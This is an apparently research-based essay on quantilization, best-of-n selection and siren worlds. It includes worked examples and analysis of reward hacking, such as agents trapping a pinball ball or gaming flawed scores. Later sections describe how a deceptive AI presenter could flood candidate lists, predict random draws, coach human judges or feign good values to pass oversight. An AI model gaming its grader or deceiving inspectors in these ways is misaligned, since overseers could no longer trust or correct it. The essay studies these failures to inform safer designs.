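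Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an ideal predictor would make errors of this kind systematically. A predictor that weighs every hypothesis consistent with its data must assign some probability to behaviour it cannot rule out in a new situation, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple to describe. An agent could therefore behave like the trusted people until something unprecedented happens and then switch to such a strategy, with only a small increase in its measured difference from the predictor.

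More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Their theorem concerns a penalty for departing from the base distribution, a method closely related to quantilization, and they found a milder version of the problem when they fine-tuned a language model. They propose a predictor that requests human help when it is uncertain, although nobody can yet run the ideal version. Their result matters a good deal for choosing whole futures, because any future much better than the present will contain situations that no training data covers.

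### Large effects that cancel

Taylor worried that even ordinary human actions might make an unsafe base distribution. Most of them could have very good or very bad effects through long chains of consequences. When people act more or less at random with respect to those consequences, the good and bad effects cancel out on average. A quantilizer might keep the bad effects without the good ones that offset them.

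Suppose that half of the candidate worlds are 1,000 units better than they look and half are 1,000 units worse. A random draw loses nothing on average. But the cost in Taylor's theorem counts only the shortfalls, which average 500 across all candidates, so the upper bound on a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is 5,000, more than the worst possible loss of 1,000. The quantilizer loses 1,000 every time if the top-scoring tenth consists entirely of worlds that are worse than they look.

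If the hidden effects are unrelated to the scores, the top tenth contains as many good effects as bad ones, and they still cancel out. This seems more likely when nobody can foresee the effects. A superintelligence might foresee them, though, and Taylor left open how serious the problem would be in practice.

### Matching *q* to the errors

A safe base distribution does not help much if *q* is wrong. Armstrong described two cases in an analysis of Taylor's proposal. In the favourable case, many worlds score high with little hidden harm, and harmful worlds predominate only among the very highest scores. Setting *q* too high then admits many mediocre worlds, while setting it too low leaves only harmful ones. In the hopeless case, worlds reach high scores only by being harmful, so no *q* below 1 works and people need a different score.

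A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how narrow the favourable range can be. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Base probability | Judged score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The hack scores highest because of a feature that the score wrongly rewards. A quantilizer choosing among these answers would get the following averages:

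| *q* | Average judged score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The best choice is *q* = 0.51, which removes only the mediocre answer. Below about 0.064, the quantilizer does worse than a plain draw. The judged score still rises slightly with every reduction in *q*, so someone who watched only the score would see each one as an improvement. *Embedded Agency* describes this danger, comparing the amount of selection to a knob that seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. Without the good answer, this would be Armstrong's hopeless case, because any selection would favour the hack over the mediocre answer.

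Armstrong proposed the rule that draws from every option within some percentage of the top score. He expected it to admit fewer mediocre options but to more often leave only bad ones. Both effects appear in the example. A margin of 5% admits the good answer and the hack, for an average true value of 0.88, while a margin of 1% admits only the hack.

He would make the variant safer by arranging for at least one harmless option to score close to the maximum. For example, the AI gets credit for one paperclip and none for more, and it has steel and simple machinery within reach. People can work out for themselves that a safe plan would succeed, and there are probably many similar plans. The cap on credit also prevents an unusual plan from scoring so high that it excludes all the others. The method relies on people being able to predict what the AI could safely do. That is reasonable for a paperclip,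 but it is much harder to be sure that a safe route to a nearly perfect world exists.

People can choose the cutoff by calculation if they know how common the errors are. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. Rewards run from 0 to 1, a fraction *f* of all states report false rewards, and high rewards are plentiful enough that at least a share 1 − *δ* of the states report *δ* or more. A robot that picks at random among those states lands in a false one with probability at most *f*/(1 − *δ*), so its expected true reward is at least

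*δ* × (1 − *f*/(1 − *δ*)).

This is highest at *δ* = 1 − √*f*, where it equals (1 − √*f*)². If 0.1% of states are false, the robot should accept rewards above about 0.97 and will fall at most 0.06 short of a perfect score. With 1% false states the shortfall can reach 0.19, and with 10% it can reach 0.53. The random choice helps because the false rewards are where a maximizer would go. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomizing would achieve nothing if false rewards were scattered at random.

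Without such knowledge, people have to tune the rule against true values. To find the best strength of selection, the method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* needs a sample of those values, perhaps from a judge too expensive to use every time. Even when researchers can measure the results, one strength may not suit every purpose. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer kind of selection on AI models that control robots. The system spread its choice over several high-scoring actions among 75 candidates, instead of always taking the top scorer. No single setting was best both for finishing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the method as a modest mitigation.

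### Benefits that the score leaves out

The possibility of unlimited hidden harm does not by itself undermine Taylor's guarantee, which allows any amount of harm in a single world as long as the average harm over the base distribution is small. The guarantee does require hidden benefit to be limited.

Carey's theorems on errors that can cancel show why. A world's unmodelled value is its true value minus its judged score. The theorems assume that people know only that a plain draw loses at most *k* on average from unmodelled value, and that an adversary chooses everything else about that value.

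If two worlds are equally likely and a selection rule picks the first 60% of the time, the adversary can make the first world worse by some amount *X* and the second better by *X*. A plain draw still loses nothing on average, so the adversary is allowed to do this, but the selection rule loses 0.6*X* − 0.4*X* = 0.2*X* on average, and *X* can be arbitrarily large. The same method works against any rule that departs from the base distribution at all, because such a rule picks some world more often than a plain draw does and another less often. A ceiling on unmodelled value restores the quantilizer's guarantee because it limits the benefits the adversary can hide in the worlds that the quantilizer avoids.

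Quantilizing also has a worse guarantee than maximizing when unmodelled value has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, *k* is 1, and no world is more than 20 worse than it looks. A maximizer is guaranteed at least 100 − 20 = 80. A 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed only 95 − 20 = 75, because the adversary can take 20 from every world in the top tenth and offset the loss with benefits in other worlds. A plain draw is guaranteed 50 − 1 = 49. If worlds can be as much as 200 worse than they look, the guarantees become −100 for the maximizer, −105 for the quantilizer and 49 for the plain draw, so drawing at random is the best choice.

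The value of a whole future may have no lower or upper limit. A future could be much worse than it looks, but also much better, for instance if it leaves people free to discover goods that no inspector thought to ask about. Selection could make those better futures rarer without anyone noticing. Taylor's assumption suits modest tasks better. In these tasks, people want a result somewhat better than their own, have included everything that matters in the score or their own example, and do not depend on rare, enormous gains from luck.

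### Three tests with human demonstrations

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a flawed score for the AI to pursue and a separate measure of true performance. Human demonstrations served as the base distribution. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and a maximizer that learned to pursue the flawed score directly.

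| Environment | Demonstrations | Flawed score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car gets | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely |

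The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizer in all three environments. They clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, and only at *q* = 0.01. Larger values of *q* brought no substantial improvement there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds for the imitator in only one of the three environments.

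The pattern of results does not follow the theory. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because its unmodelled value is a penalty for trapping the ball and can never be positive. The amount of data may partly explain this. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and about 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. Leaning forward also correlated with better performance among the human players in Hopper, so the highest-scoring demonstrations were in fact better. The tests support quantilizing rather than maximizing a bad score, but they give only a weak reason to select among good examples when people already have them to copy.

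### Repeated choices

The 1/*q* limit applies to a single choice and can grow quickly with repeated use of the rule. Taylor illustrated this with two games in which a player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. The base distribution is uniform, and *q* is one eighth.

A quantilizer that treats the two games as one decision picks at random from the eighth of all pairs whose numbers add up to at least 1.5. A quantilizer that treats them separately picks a number above 0.875 in each game, and one pair in 64 has both numbers that high. If all the hidden harm lies among those pairs, separate choices multiply it by 64, while the joint choice multiplies it by at most 8.

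Choosing separately is riskier than choosing jointly, but it raises the player's average total from 1.67 to 1.875. A joint quantilizer with *q* = 1/64 would do slightly better, averaging 1.88 at the same limit of 64 as the separate choices.

The same arithmetic applies if people choose the future one year at a time. Ten yearly choices with *q* = 0.1 can multiply hidden harm by ten billion. To hold the total factor to 10, they would have to sample from the top 79% of candidates each year, which leaves very little selection. Choosing a complete future in one step avoids this compounding, but only if people accept the first result. If they run a 0.1-quantilizer five times and keep the result they like best, the factor can rise from 10 to 50.

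Separate choices are safe if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each one. The factor in the two games then stays at 8. Taylor gave an example in which the harms don't add up this way. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution makes the two equally likely. Somewhere a computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the AI's trades spell out the code of an unfriendly superintelligence, each trade is at most twice as likely as under random trading, but the whole sequence is about 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

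Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, extended quantilization to sequences by attaching the hidden harm to the states an agent passes through. The agent has a reference policy, such as typical human behaviour, and compares how much of its time each policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. Let *F* be the largest factor by which a new policy increases the share of time in any state, and let *k* be the average hidden harm under the reference policy. The new policy's guaranteed value is then

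(average judged score) − *k* × *F*.

If people spend 1% of their time in some state and the agent would spend 20%, *F* is at least 20. The guarantee is the same as for a single choice, with *F* in place of 1/*q*, but the best policy is no longer a random pick from a top fraction. Kosoy proved that this policy need only depend on the current state if the discounting is steady, and that a computer can find it in a time that grows reasonably with the number of states, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing. The theorem would still not cover the stock-trading example if the state recorded only the latest trade. It would if the state recorded the whole file, but then there would be far too many states for any computer to find the policy.

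The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) resembles Kosoy's version. It estimates how often an agent visits each state, finds the worst reward function that fits what people know, and trains the agent to do better under that function. The paper proves that this training approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the result, but not that it finds the best policy.

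The risk has no obvious limit when quantilizers shape other quantilizers. *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a scheme in which each round produces the scores and the base distribution for the next. One bad pick can spoil every later round, and the limit on catastrophic risk loosens each time. If each round becomes better at detecting catastrophes, the post suggests, the added risks might shrink fast enough to keep the total small. For example, a first risk of one in 1,000 that halved every round would add up to two in 1,000. The post gives no argument that the risks would shrink that fast. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

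### A maximizer with a short message

An early critic of Taylor's proposal argued that quantilization is not a new kind of restraint, because a *q*-quantilizer scores about as well as a perfect maximizer whose strategy must fit into log₂(1/*q*) bits, plus or minus a constant. That is about 7 bits for *q* = 0.01 and 20 bits for *q* = 0.000001. The critic believed that MIRI had considered and rejected controlling an AI by limiting its output, and concluded that quantilizers fail too.

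The argument works in both directions. Suppose the base distribution consists of random programs. A program of *n* bits has a probability of about 2^−*n*, so everything in the top 2^−*n* of the distribution scores at least as well as the best such program. In the other direction, a maximizer can use a fixed formula to list strategies that look random. A strategy from the top 2^−*n* will probably appear within a small multiple of 2^*n* entries, and stating its position on the list takes little more than *n* bits.

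If the base is random programs, the critic's equivalence holds for hidden harm as well as scores. A maximizer that always runs a particular *n*-bit program makes it about 2^*n* times as likely as it is under the base, and a quantilizer with *q* = 2^-*n* can raise its probability by at most the same factor. But Taylor intended a safer base. Suppose that a 20-bit command would start a disaster and that people would issue it once in 10^12 decisions. A maximizer limited to 20 bits may issue it every time, while a quantilizer with *q* at one in a million issues it at most once in a million decisions. The equivalence fails here because the command is short but people rarely issue it.

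The argument becomes much stronger again if the base distribution is a learned model of people instead of the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues show that, in unprecedented situations, an ideal predictor gives simple behaviour a probability that depends on how briefly the behaviour can be described, even if no person would ever behave that way.

For a powerful search, the number of bits of selection matters more than what the selection rule is called. If one candidate world in 1,000 is acceptable, ten bits may be enough, and expected hidden harm grows at most about a thousandfold. If the rate is one in 10^100, as in Armstrong's example, people need about 332 bits, and the limit on expected hidden harm is 10^100 times the original amount. For that limit to be reassuring, they would have to know that siren worlds were far rarer than one in 10^100, and quantilization was supposed to make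 such knowledge unnecessary. Twenty bits take about a million samples, and each further bit doubles both the number of samples and the limit on expected harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that sampling gains few bits for the number of samples it takes, and predicts that larger models with longer training will be a more efficient way to get better results.

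## The rules compared on one example

Nobody can count the harmful worlds among real futures, so this comparison uses an invented population of a million equally likely worlds.

| Kind of world | Number | True value of each | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds that fail the bar | 989,900 | 0 | Below the bar |
| Acceptable worlds | 10,000 | 10 | Above the bar |
| Marketing worlds | 99 | −10 | Above every acceptable world |
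| Siren world | 1 | −1,000 | Highest of all |

A value of 0 means that the world is as good as keeping the present. Draws are independent, so the same world can come up twice. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Chance of an acceptable world | Chance of a marketing world | Chance of the siren | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1% | 0.0099% | 0.0001% | 0.098 |
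| Maximizing over all worlds | 0 | 0 | 100% | −1,000 |
| Random pick among the worlds that pass | 99.0% | 0.98% | 0.0099% | 9.70 |
| First-past-the-post, about 99 draws | 99.0% | 0.98% | 0.0099% | 9.70 |
| Best of 100 | 62.8% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 6.1 |
| Best of 350 | 93.7% | 3.4% | 0.035% | 8.7 |
| Best of 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.4% | 0.1% | 7.1 |
| Best of 10,000 | 36.8% | 62.2% | 1.0% | −12.5 |
| Quantilizing, *q* = 0.1 | 10% | 0.099% | 0.001% | 0.98 |
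| Quantilizing, *q* = 0.01 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 9.70 |
| Quantilizing, *q* = 0.001 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 7.0 |
| Quantilizing, *q* = 0.0001 | 0 | 99% | 1% | −19.9 |

### How the entries come about

Maximizing needs no calculation, because the siren has the highest score and the search is certain to find it.

For the random pick, 10,100 worlds pass the bar, and their average true value is

(10,000 × 10 − 99 × 10 − 1,000) / 10,100 = 98,010 / 10,100 = 9.70.

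First-past-the-post search has the same expected value and takes 1,000,000/10,100, or about 99, draws on average.

Best-of-350 depends on which kinds of world turn up in the sample. The sample includes the siren with probability 1 − 0.999999^350, which is 0.035%. It contains neither the siren nor a marketing world with probability 0.9999^350, or 96.56%, and no passing world at all with probability 0.9899^350, or 2.86%. An acceptable world therefore wins 96.56% − 2.86% = 93.70% of the time, and a marketing world wins the remaining 3.40%. The expected value is

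0.937 × 10 − 0.034 × 10 − 0.00035 × 1,000 = 8.7.

With *q* = 0.001, the quantilizer picks from the top 1,000 worlds, which are the siren, the 99 marketing worlds and 900 acceptable ones. Their average is (9,000 − 990 − 1,000)/1,000 = 7.0. With *q* = 0.1, the draw is too wide because it includes 89,900 worlds that fail as well as all those that pass, so about nine picks out of ten gain nothing.

The fixed bar does so well partly because the example sets it in the ideal place, exactly at the lower edge of the acceptable worlds. A bar that only the top 1,000 worlds could pass would give the same 7.0 as the quantilizer, and one that let in the top 100,000 would give 0.98.

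### More draws with and without a cap

Best-of-*n* improves up to about 350 draws and then gets worse, and its expected value is below zero from about 3,800 draws. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-*n* can perform optimally with an ideal *n* if the base distribution covers good answers well enough, but that a large *n* leads it to select answers that the score overrates.

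Expected value has only one peak here because true value rises once and then falls as one goes up the ranking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* is too broad in stating that best-of-*n* never has more than one turning point for any bounded true values. Suppose the top-scoring world were a real utopia worth 1,000 instead of a siren. The expected value would then rise to 9.5 at about 465 draws, fall to 7.0 at about 6,900 as marketing worlds became the usual pick, and climb towards 1,000 after that. A decline in results therefore does not prove that more searching would keep making them worse.

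People can also draw more worlds without taking more risk if they use the sampled form of quantilization, keeping the top *N*/*M* of *N* candidates and picking one of those at random. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that the guarantee for this method does not weaken as *N* grows. With *M* = 100, the invented population gives these results:

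| Worlds drawn | Worlds kept | Expected value of a random pick from those kept | Expected value of taking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.4 | −12.5 |

As the sample grows, its top hundredth more closely resembles the top hundredth of the whole population, so the random pick approaches 9.70. A larger sample would only make someone who takes the best more likely to find a marketing world or the siren.

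Sriraman and Block also prove that well-tuned best-of-*n* is close to optimal, but both of their results are about win rate, the chance that the chosen option is better than a random draw from the base distribution, with a tie counting as half a win. By that measure, the best sample size in the invented population is about 390, which has a win rate of 95%. The best sample size would be the same if the siren were worth −1,000,000, because win rate ignores the size of a loss. Best-of-390 would then have an expected value of about −381, and people would do better not to search. Win rate is therefore a poor guide for choosing a future that could be catastrophic, though it may suit a comparison of chatbot answers.

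### Checking the 1/*q* limit

The marketing worlds have a hidden cost of 10 each and the siren has a hidden cost of 1,000, so the expected cost of one random draw is

(99 × 10 + 1,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.00199.

With *q* = 0.01, the same total harm is spread over 10,000 worlds instead of a million, so the expected harm is 1,990/10,000 = 0.199, exactly 1/*q* = 100 times the original. The acceptable worlds contribute 9.9 to the average, so the overall average is 9.9 − 0.199 ≈ 9.70.

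| *q* | Limit on expected hidden cost | Actual expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| 0.01 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| 0.001 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.0001 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| 0.00001 | 199 | 109 |
| 0.000001 | 1,990 | 1,000 |

The cost equals the limit as long as the quantilizer picks from a set that includes all 100 harmful worlds. At *q* = 0.00001 it picks from only ten worlds, the siren and nine marketing worlds, which leaves out the other 90 harmful worlds.

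Best-of-100 has the same limit as quantilizing with *q* = 0.01 and almost the same hidden cost, but its expected value is lower, at 6.1, because 36% of its 100-world samples contain no passing world. At a limit of 1,000, best-of-1,000 does slightly better than the quantilizer, with 7.1 against 7.0. This reversal is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which is about the *judged* score. In this example the worst worlds have the highest judged scores, so choosing higher-scoring worlds can lower the true value.

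### The price of not looking for the best

Suppose that ten of the 10,000 acceptable worlds are worth 100 each instead of 10. The random pick now averages

(9,990 × 10 + 10 × 100 − 1,990) / 10,100 = 9.79,

which is only 0.09 more than before. It finds one of the ten about once in a thousand attempts, while someone who could recognize them would get 100 every time.

A narrower selection does not recover this loss, even if the inspector correctly ranks the ten above all the other acceptable worlds, because the ten still rank below the marketing worlds and the siren. Quantilizing with *q* = 0.001 gives 7.9, and best-of-*n* reaches about 9.0 at most.

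But that depends on how good the ten worlds are. If each is worth *V*, a random pick from the top *N* worlds, for any *N* from 110 to 10,100, has an expected value of

10 + (10*V* − 3,090) / *N*.

When *V* is below 309, the fraction is negative and a wider draw is better. When *V* is above 309, the narrowest draw that includes all ten is the best in this range. If each of the ten is worth 1,000, picking from the top 110 gives an expected value of 72.8, against 10.7 for a random pick among all the worlds that pass. That average comes from winning 1,000 about one time in eleven. Nine times in ten the people get a marketing world, and about one time in 110 they get the siren. They can choose a future only once, so they may reasonably refuse that gamble despite its higher average.

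### The breaking point

Return to the original population and add sirens, turning worlds that used to fail into sirens one by one. With *s* sirens, the passing worlds have a total value of

100,000 − 990 − 1,000*s*,

which reaches zero when *s* is about 99. At that point sirens are just under 1% of the passing worlds, and the random pick is worth no more than keeping the present. It takes so few because each siren cancels the benefit of 100 acceptable worlds. Marketing worlds are far less damaging, and it would take about 9,900 of them, nearly as many as there are acceptable worlds, to have the same effect alongside the original siren.

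The other rules do no better. With 99 sirens, best-of-350 falls from 8.7 to about −25, and quantilizing with *q* = 0.01 falls from 9.70 to about −0.2. People would have little warning, because the share of worlds that pass the bar would rise only from 1.01% to 1.02%.

A much larger share of bad options is tolerable when the harm each can do is limited. Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilizing agent on a small grid in which one tile reported a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false tile and averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. Choosing uniformly at random among the tiles whose reported reward passes a threshold of 0.2 should average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The quantilizing agent averaged 0.38,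 0.59 and 0.74. Even with one goal tile, when half of the passing tiles were false, it earned a good part of the available reward.

Bars of 0.5 and 0.8 let in the same tiles as a bar of 0.2, but with one goal tile the agent averaged only 0.13 and 0.05 at those bars. The rule does not explain this difference, so it must have come from how the agent learned or moved around the grid.

### Which conclusions depend on the numbers

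The best sample size, the best *q* and the breaking point all depend on numbers that nobody knows for real futures. If the marketing and siren worlds were each 100 times rarer, the best sample size would be about 800 instead of 350 and would give 9.97, almost as much as the random pick. If fewer than 199 of the million worlds were acceptable, their total value would be less than the harm of 1,990, and no rule in the comparison would be better than keeping the present.

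That threshold arises because every rule in the comparison gives a world at least as good a chance as any lower-scoring world. When all the harmful worlds outscore all the acceptable ones, each harmful world is therefore at least as likely to win as each acceptable world. If the acceptable worlds are all equally good and together outweigh the harm, the best such rule makes all the passing worlds equally likely and excludes the rest, as the random pick does. If the harm is greater, every such rule does worse than keeping the present, and one random draw from the whole population loses least because it usually produces a world that fails. In the original population, a rule that skipped the top 100 worlds could reach 10, but its users would have to know where the harmful worlds end.

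Whether moderate selection helps depends on the population. According to *when to use quantilization*, quantilizing is best when some options are both fairly common and much better than a typical draw, and a plain draw from the base distribution is best otherwise. The acceptable worlds meet both conditions, since they make up 1% of the population and are worth about 100 times the average draw.

Wahi's example uses a small invented set of outputs with an average true reward of 0.31 before selection. Under one of two flawed scores, best-of-*n* only lowers the true reward, because the score overrates an output that is easy to sample. Limiting how far a method can move from the base distribution does not guarantee safety either. One such method reached a true reward of 0.60 under the second score but only 0.04 under the first.

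The result depends most on where the harmful worlds rank by score in the invented population. If the same 100 harmful worlds were ranked at random among the 10,100 that pass, the top scorer would be no more likely to be harmful than any other world in that group. Maximizing over all million worlds would then have an expected value of 9.70, the same as the random pick. If the harmful worlds scored lower than every acceptable world, maximizing would give 10 and the random pick would be worse. Neither change affects the number of sirens or the harm they do, so the rarity of sirens alone cannot justify optimizing less.

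## When the presenter controls the list

The random pick did well on the invented population because nobody influenced the draw. In the thought experiment that gave siren worlds their name, an evil AI's only power is to decide which worlds people see.

One reader of *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* asked what would stop such an AI from showing only evil worlds disguised as good ones, and guessed that satisficing would then be as much trouble as optimizing. Armstrong agreed that with an evil oracle, satisficers are in just as much trouble as maximizers, and probably more, but he did not explain why satisficing might be worse. A likely reason is that a world that only has to meet a threshold needs less machinery for impressing the inspector than one that has to beat every rival, which leaves more room for misery.

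The commenter who compared the search to pressing a button similarly concluded that nobody should press it even once if the AI can choose which worlds it generates. The first world would almost inevitably be a siren that the person could not bring themselves to refuse.

Armstrong's defence was that siren worlds are a problem even without an evil oracle, and his remedies do apply to blind searches. But people are far more likely to ask an AI for a plan than to search blindly through possible universes, so the case he conceded is the more practical one.

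### A list that is partly the presenter's work

If the presenter designed a fraction *f* of the passing worlds as sirens, a random pick from the passing worlds selects a siren with probability *f*. Picking the top scorer selects a siren almost every time if the list contains even one, since the presenter knows the inspection criteria and can design a world to outscore the rest. With one siren among 1,000 passing worlds, a random pick selects it once in 1,000 attempts on average. With 500 sirens, a random pick fails half the time, and with 1,000, both rules always select a siren.

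Choosing at random therefore helps a great deal while *f* is small. But *f* can be much larger than the presenter's share of the candidates, because its worlds nearly all pass and most other worlds don't. If the presenter supplies a share *g* of all candidates, every one of its worlds passes, and the others pass at a rate *p*, then

*f* = *g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*p*).

For a presenter that supplies 1% of the candidates, this gives:

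| Pass rate of the other worlds | Share of passing worlds that are sirens |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

Raising the threshold for accepting a future, as people who distrust the presenter may want to do, makes their position worse. Quantilization has the same problem once the presenter's sirens make up a share *q* of the base distribution.

A deceptive contributor can also flood the list. If 99 contributors submit ten passing worlds each and one submits a million slightly different sirens, a random pick from the pooled worlds is a siren 99.9% of the time. Picking a contributor at random first, and then one of that contributor's passing worlds, lowers this to 1%. This method works only if the contributors are separate, since a single AI could pose as many of them.

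### A draw the presenter cannot influence

The random choice protects people only if the candidates come from a source that the presenter does not steer. A trustworthy base distribution is hard to find even without an opponent, and a presenter could corrupt one indirectly, for instance by writing the program that generates the candidates or the text it is trained on.

The draw also needs protection from the presenter. In first-past-the-post search, whoever sets the order of the worlds decides the outcome, so one siren among a billion worlds is enough if it comes first. A computer's random-number generator doesn't help if the presenter can predict it. If the presenter knows that the program will select world 617, it can put a single siren in that position. People should therefore fix the list first and then draw from it using a source of chance that the presenter can't predict, such as dice.

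Inspectors should also draw a world at random before looking at the list. An inspector who studies the whole list first may find a siren world that persuades them not to draw at random. Each time they reject a world and draw again, they risk drawing a siren world.

If people generate the candidates and the choice among them is random, the presenter has no obvious role, though it could still forecast the consequences of each option, as in the proposal with 25 decisions. But a real AI, unlike the one in Armstrong's thought experiment, might forecast dishonestly. It would then control how good each option looks, which is about as useful to it as controlling the list.

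*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) offers two designs for an oracle that would not manipulate its users into releasing it but would still have a reason to give helpful answers. One chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it, and the other can transmit only a little information. The second design can also be applied to choosing worlds. If people draw 1,000 worlds themselves and the AI may only name a number from 1 to 1,000, even an evil AI can pick a siren only if the draw included one, so the risk is the same as in best-of-1,000.

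### Why an AI that seeks approval looks for the judge's mistakes

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 against building any design of this kind, in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and aims only for high marks from another part, the grader. If the grader makes mistakes that raise a plan's mark, the actor is searching for those mistakes. This is true even if the actor isn't evil and doesn't tamper with the grader's hardware, as long as it is good at finding plans with high marks.

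They illustrate this with a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. She could raise a child who cares about those things, or one who cares about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well. At first the two children act alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve time near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that a meaningless pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child would have no reason to draw the scribbles, because they don't involve any work.

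Turner and Baker add that the problem doesn't get easier when the goal is simple. A grader for planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe would also have flaws that a superintelligent actor could exploit, so they conclude that the difficulty comes from the arrangement, not the complexity of human values.

Turner and Baker argue that the common claim that checking a plan is easier than inventing one fails when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs plans to get past it. They are about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor, though both figures are personal judgments.

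They briefly discuss the milder selection rules. Besides Turner's worry that plans chosen at random from those that pass would involve building a malign superintelligence, they consider a grader that caps scores at 1, so that a merely good plan can earn full marks. They expect many bad plans would earn full marks too. For quantilizing, they ask which base distribution and cutoff to use, and whether any cutoff would work if all possible plans were equally likely.

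The reply to quantilizing is weak as a general objection, because Taylor never meant the base distribution to make every possible plan equally likely. The main argument is much stronger against an AI told to find a world that passes inspection than against people who draw worlds themselves, since a blind draw does not select for the inspector's mistakes. Turner and Baker accept something close to this. A person who compares three research directions while grumpy may choose the wrong one, but three options give little opportunity for an enormous error.

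Their alternative is an AI that resembles the first child and values the goal itself. It would still evaluate its plans, much as a person might consider five ways to spend the day with a brother and choose the one that sounds most fun. The person evaluates plans in order to have fun, so they would not look for a plan that merely tricked them into expecting it. People who could build such an AI would have little need for a contest between presenter and inspector. But they would have to instil the right values and find out whether they had succeeded, and an AI with other values could imitate the first child for as long as that served its goals.

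### Judges that are harder to fool

Another response is to keep the presenter and improve the judge. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested simulating the brain of somebody who understands liberty and forbidding the AI to do anything that this person thinks violates liberty. Armstrong answered that torture, seduction or a particular way of asking can get any answer out of any brain. An AI told to pursue a goal subject to the simulated person's approval would adopt whatever definition of "approve" hindered it least, so most of the problem is defining a fair way to ask the question.

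Another commenter proposed a test of how much people's stated wishes leave out. People would give the AI half the conditions they care about, keep the other half secret, and count how often its worlds meet the secret ones. This might be informative with a neutral AI, but an evil one could guess the missing conditions and satisfy them until the tests ended.

Keeping the inspection unpredictable works better if the presenter must commit to a world before people decide where to look, because the presenter then can't ensure that all the bad facts lie outside the inspection. In the earlier example, a world consists of 1,000 yes-or-no facts and the inspector can check 100. If the inspector picks the 100 at random after the world is fixed, a world with 10 visibly bad facts escapes detection 35% of the time, and one with 50 escapes less than 0.5% of the time. This doesn't help detect evil that lies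 in how thousands of facts fit together, which is the kind Armstrong's siren world hides.

Armstrong kept looking for better judges in posts such as *Assessors that are hard to seduce* (2015) and *Humans as a truth channel* (2017). In the 2017 scheme, one AI gives a human an answer, and a second AI then questions the human to check whether they have understood it. Doing this every time would be slow, so the full procedure runs only about once in a thousand cases, and the first AI's motivation comes entirely from those cases. Armstrong left open what the second AI would have to ask to guarantee real understanding of the things people care about, and he put off the question of how the scheme would handle siren worlds. A presenter that could predict the questions could presumably coach the human to answer them without real understanding.

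Rival AIs might also expose each other's sirens. In debate, AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and Abram Demski discussed what this requires of the judge in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). A critic that points to a single bad fact spares the inspector from searching for it among the 1,000. But the inspector must still recognize that the fact is bad, and false accusations against good worlds must be less convincing than true ones against sirens. Neither condition seems certain to hold when the debaters are superintelligent.

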